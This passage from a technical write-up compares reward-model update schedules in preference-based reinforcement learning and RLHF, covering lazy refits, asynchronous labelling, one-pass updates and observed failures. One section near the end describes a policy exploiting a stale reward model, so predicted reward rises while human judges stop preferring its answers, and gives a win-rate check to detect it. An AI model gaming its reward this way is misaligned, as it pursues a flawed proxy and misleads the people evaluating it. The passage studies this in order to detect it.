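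Performance suffered more when there were very few switches. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier method by Matsushima and colleagues that deployed only about ten policies during training. Even with about ten times as much data, this method achieved substantially lower final rewards than soft actor-critic, a standard method that switches constantly. The two methods also learn differently, so the number of deployments may not explain the whole gap.

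### Language models

Language-model teams usually update their models periodically. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the standard loop, in which one policy produces many pairs of answers between updates, and these answers usually vary only because of the policy's own randomness.

Update frequency also affects exploration, because updating ten times as often produces ten times as many policies to gather data. If the results improve, the cause could be the fresher reward model or the more varied answers.

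In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report the most striking result for frequent updates. Using Gemma language models, they updated both the reward model and the language model incrementally as labels came in. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000.

The comparison with offline RLHF does not isolate the effect of updating more often, because the online method differs in three other ways. It adds a small positive amount to every training signal, uses a reward network that estimates the uncertainty in its predictions, and selects comparisons by how informative they are expected to be. Any of these could account for part of the tenfold reduction in labels. To isolate the effect of update frequency, an experiment would have to keep all three features and the number of labels fixed, and vary only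 the number of updates.

Asghari and colleagues also extrapolate that a million online labels would match a billion offline labels. This assumes that the advantage grows from a factor of 10 to a factor of 1,000 while the number of online labels grows by a factor of 50. The number of offline labels needed would then grow roughly as the 2.2nd power of the number of online labels. A power of 2 would arise if the error fell like $1/n$ online and like $1/\sqrt n$ offline, so the forecast is not absurd. But it goes far beyond the measured range, which makes it an unreliable basis for a team's budget.

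A project that needs fewer labels can still take longer if the learner requests them one at a time. Suppose each label takes one minute. A hundred annotators working in parallel can produce 200,000 labels in about 33 hours. If the learner waits for each label before requesting the next, 20,000 labels take about 333 hours, or two weeks around the clock. To benefit fully from needing fewer labels, the learner has to keep many requests open at once.

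### Asynchronous updating

An asynchronous learner keeps running policies without pausing while it waits for labels, so its estimate always lags behind its data. The earlier comparison of $V$ and $W$ also shows how much this lag matters, because $W$ includes the comparisons still awaiting labels and $V$ does not yet.

Suppose a label takes an hour to arrive and a round takes a minute, so 60 comparisons are pending at any time. If the data spread evenly over all features and the learner already has 1,000 labels, the pending ones would increase every eigenvalue of $V$ by about 6%. The delay therefore increases the uncertainty about any comparison by only about 3%. With 20 labels, the same delay doubles the uncertainty. A team could therefore wait for labels at the start and run asynchronously afterwards.

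This calculation covers only the reward estimate. Language-model training can have a second lag, because the policy may be training on answers from an earlier version of itself. The bounds for linear rewards do not measure how much this lag harms a neural network.

### One-pass updates

Another approach is to make each update cheap instead of rare. In one-pass reward modelling, the learner adjusts its estimate once for each new label and then discards the label. It keeps only the current estimate $\theta$ and a matrix $H$, which starts at $\lambda I$. For a new comparison with feature difference $x$ and label $y$, a simple version computes

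$$H\leftarrow H+\dot\sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle)\,xx^\top,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+H^{-1}x\,\big(y-\sigma(\langle\theta,x\rangle)\big),$$

where $\dot\sigma$ is the slope of $\sigma$. The estimate moves further when the label is surprising and when $x$ points in a direction with little data.

With one feature, $\lambda=1$ and a starting estimate of 0, the one-pass estimate is 0.669 after two comparisons with $x=1$ and $y=1$. A full refit with a matching penalty, $\theta^2/2$, gives 0.675. The approximation is worse if trajectories differ a lot. After a single comparison with $x=10$ and $y=1$, the one-pass estimate is 0.19 and the refit gives 0.34. The learner has discarded the label, so it cannot reuse it to correct this error. The confidence ellipsoid for the maximum likelihood estimate does not automatically apply to the one-pass estimate, which needs its own proof.

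The next table compares the computation needed for 20,000 labels and ten features, assuming each refit goes through the data 100 times. The lazy learner uses batches of doubling length and updates once more at the end. The multiplication counts are rough estimates for fitting the reward.

| Method | Multiplications | What the learner stores | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit after every label | 200 billion | All labelled comparisons | 20,000 |
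| Lazy refit | 53 million | All labelled comparisons | 15 |
| One-pass | 2 million | $\theta$ and $H$ | 20,000 |

Lazy refitting removes nearly all the computation, and one-pass updates remove most of the rest. With ten features, both methods need negligible computation compared with training a policy. One-pass updates are more useful when the learner cannot store old comparisons, for example on a small device or for privacy reasons.

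Updates that take little compute do not reduce the wait for annotators unless the learner also updates infrequently, by collecting a batch of labels and processing them in a single pass.

### Failures reported with neural networks

The order of the labels may affect a neural reward model that continues training from its previous weights, though it does not affect a linear one fitted by maximum likelihood. Heo et al. describe an example from robot learning in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. If the learner requests labels only on behaviour typical of its current policy, the reward model can overfit to early feedback and then overestimate rewards.

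PoLiCER selectively resets the reward model and the network that predicts future reward. It outperformed existing methods on simulated walking and manipulation tasks. This result supports the method as a whole, but does not show how much the resets contribute.

Overfitting to early labels could be a particular problem for lazy schedules, because the first batches contain only a few comparisons. If a team trains a large network until it fits them perfectly, later batches may not fully correct the overfitting. A simple check is to train a second network from scratch on all the labels and see whether it ranks recent trajectories differently. If it does, the team should refit from scratch at each update, which is practical under a lazy schedule because updates are infrequent.

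Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point to another weakness. Methods that save human effort by choosing better queries tend to neglect how much of the possible behaviour the stored comparisons cover, and this coverage determines how reliable the reward model is. Label selection in LRPO-OD has the same limit because it can only pick pairs the policies have already produced. If no pair in a batch shows the robot turning left, even perfect selection gives no information about left turns. A new policy that often visits states far from every labelled trajectory is a sign of this problem.

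Xu and colleagues also found that a network's actions are an unreliable signal for when to switch policies. In Pong, the share of states in which the policy chose a different action fluctuated strongly after single training updates, while the network's hidden features changed much more smoothly. A team that switches whenever its policy's actions have changed enough may therefore be reacting to noise.

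### Failures to expect from the theory

The remaining problems follow from the assumptions behind lazy updating. The experiments above did not measure these problems, but a team can check for each one.

Late batches are long, so the policy has more time to find and exploit errors in a neural reward model that has become stale. The predicted reward then keeps rising while judges stop preferring the new answers. To detect this, the team can have judges label 100 new comparisons between the current policy and the comparison policy. If the model predicts an average win rate of 80% for the current policy but judges prefer its answers in only 60% of comparisons, the gap is about five standard errors, and the learner should update immediately.

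Refitting the reward network can change its features. Suppose a refit doubles the scale of all ten features in the last layer without adding any information. Apart from the contribution of $\lambda$, the determinant grows by a factor of $4^{10}$, or about a million, which would count as 20 doublings. A refit can also hide real uncertainty by changing the features' direction. Suppose 100 comparisons differed only in the first feature before the refit and differ only in the second after it. With $\lambda=1$, the old matrix gives an uncertainty of $0.1\beta$ for the first feature, when the correct value is $\beta$.

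The learner can remove the mismatch by storing the trajectories and recomputing $V$ with the current features after every refit. It must then use the same features for $W$ until the next update. For 20,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, recomputing $V$ takes about 340 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics card can do in seconds. The regret guarantee still does not apply, because it assumes that the features are fixed throughout the run.

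A linear model can fail because it has too few comparisons for its number of features. With 1,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, at least 3,096 directions in feature space have no data. If the 1,000 feature differences are linearly independent, a model with no limit on its weights can fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so high accuracy on the training labels doesn't show that it will predict new ones. A model that has failed this way scores near 50% on held-out comparisons. More frequent updates would not fix this. The team needs fewer features, a stronger penalty on the weights or more labels.

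To catch drift in annotators' standards that a long batch would hide, a team can have different people from the same pool relabel some old comparisons. The team should compare agreement between sessions with agreement within one session, because people disagree even when nothing has changed. If 80% of the pool prefers the first trajectory of a pair, two independent answers agree only 68% of the time. If the pool's preference on such pairs shifts to an even split, agreement with the old labels falls to 50%, a drop that 200 repeated comparisons are enough to detect. Refitting to all the data would then average the old and new standards, so the team would also have to discard old labels or give them less weight.
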